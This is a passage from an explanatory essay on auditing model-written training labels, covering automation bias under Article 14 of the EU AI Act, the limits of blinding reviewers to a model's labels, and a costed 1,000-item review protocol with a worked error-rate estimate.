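European law puts much of its emphasis on making overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job candidates. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this possible tendency (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it probably doesn't apply to a developer's audit of training labels, but it is a prominent example of how lawmakers have approached the same problem.

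Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat this as a duty to display a notice. They argue that the Act also requires oversight to be effective, so a notice that changes nothing should not be enough. They also note that the duty falls on the company that provides the system, while the organisation that uses it controls workload, training and other causes of the bias. A provider might even respond by encouraging overseers to reject too many outputs, including correct ones.

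Enforcement would be difficult. A single decision rarely proves that someone was biased, and a court would need to know what the unbiased decision should have been. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions. That looks unpromising given the labelling experiments, in which workers who checked emissions tables spent almost exactly as long on wrong statements as on right ones, and the New York crowdworkers took longer when they had suggestions. Records of each overseer's judgment before and after seeing the output, over many decisions, would be much better evidence.

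### What blinding cannot hide

Recchia and colleagues warn that a reviewer who can't see the model's label may still be able to guess it. An audit may therefore need reviewers who haven't worked with the model before.

Reviewers might also ask a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers not to, but a company has little control over what people do on their own computers. Someone who pastes the flatmate message into a chatbot may get a verdict from the same model whose label the developer has hidden, or from one that tends to give similar labels. A developer could look for reviewers who repeat the model's unusual mistakes far more often than their colleagues do. That pattern would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that a reviewer had used a chatbot, since some people will interpret the guideline the same way without any help.

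The model may also have influenced the guidelines. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* judged sentences before seeing a model's answers, but they followed guidelines that GPT-4o had helped develop. For each language, GPT-4o examined up to 100 sentences and suggested what people seemed to be looking for when they applied a label. Language experts reviewed these suggestions and combined them into more detailed rules. Under the new rules, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as evidence that the speaker was a vegetarian.

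The relabelling changed some parts of the dataset a great deal. For the speaker's gender, the kappa between the old and new labels was above .9 in Japanese and Italian but below .1 in English and Chinese. The researchers attribute this to differences in how annotators inferred gender, and they had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the model and the old labels disagreed. GPT-4o may therefore have had little to do with the changes. But if its suggestions did shift a definition, hiding its labels would not have shielded the annotators from its influence, because their instructions would have contained its interpretation.

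A model can also influence people through the items they review. Three language models wrote the scenarios for *PrivacyAlign* and chose which pairs of messages people would see. They kept a pair only if all three agreed that at least one message leaked something sensitive and a majority agreed on which message was better. People could mark leaks that the models had missed in these pairs, but they never saw the pairs that the models rejected. In the school example, the story also mentions information "that must not reach school administration", which is a cue to what annotators should regard as private. On-screen instructions warned them that the story might contain such cues and asked them to use their own judgment.

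### A protocol for 1,000 items

The protocol below combines these designs, but nobody has tested them together. It assumes that a developer has a large set of model-written labels and can have people review 1,000 items.

| Items | How the developer chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | At random from the whole dataset | Estimating the error rate |
| 200 | Labels with low confidence, or on which two models disagree | Finding labels to correct |
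| 100 | Test items with a wrong label and rationale attached | Measuring the model's influence on reviewers |

1. The people who wrote the guideline settle its definitions and decide the right labels for the test items before they see any model's answers. Half of the test items contain slips and half contain differences of interpretation.
2. Reviewers label all 1,000 items in a mixed order. They see only the request, the answer and the guideline, and the software locks each label once they submit it.
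3. After the reviewers have finished every item, the 200 doubtful items and the 100 test items return with the model's label and rationale. Reviewers may revise their answers, and the software keeps both versions. On the test items, the share of correct first answers that reviewers abandon shows how strongly the model's reasoning influences them.
4. Among the 700 random items, the guideline's writers label every one on which the reviewer and the model disagreed, together with 100 of those on which they agreed. The software mixes the two groups and hides all earlier answers.
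5. The developer estimates the error rate from the 700 random items alone, corrects the wrong labels found in either of the first two groups, and deletes the test items before training.

Suppose reviewers disagree with the model on 60 of the 700 random items, and the writers find that the model was wrong on 26 of them. The writers also check 100 of the agreements and find one wrong label. Each of those 100 stands for 6.4 of the 640 agreements, so the estimated total is 26 + 6.4, or about 32 wrong labels, an error rate of 4.6 per cent. The estimate is rough, since a second wrong label in that sample would raise the rate to 5.5 per cent. If many of the 26 errors involve the same word, the developer should also clarify the guideline and have the model relabel the affected data.

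At 15 items an hour and *PrivacyAlign*'s pay rate of £10 an hour, the blind labels would cost about £670, and the second look at 300 items would add somewhat less than a third of that. The writers' time is likely to be scarcer than money, because they have to label about 260 items. The next audit would also need new reviewers, since the current ones will have learned how the model applies the guideline. A team with less money could leave out the doubtful items, the test items and the second look, and still estimate the error rate from the 700 blind labels and the writers' decisions.
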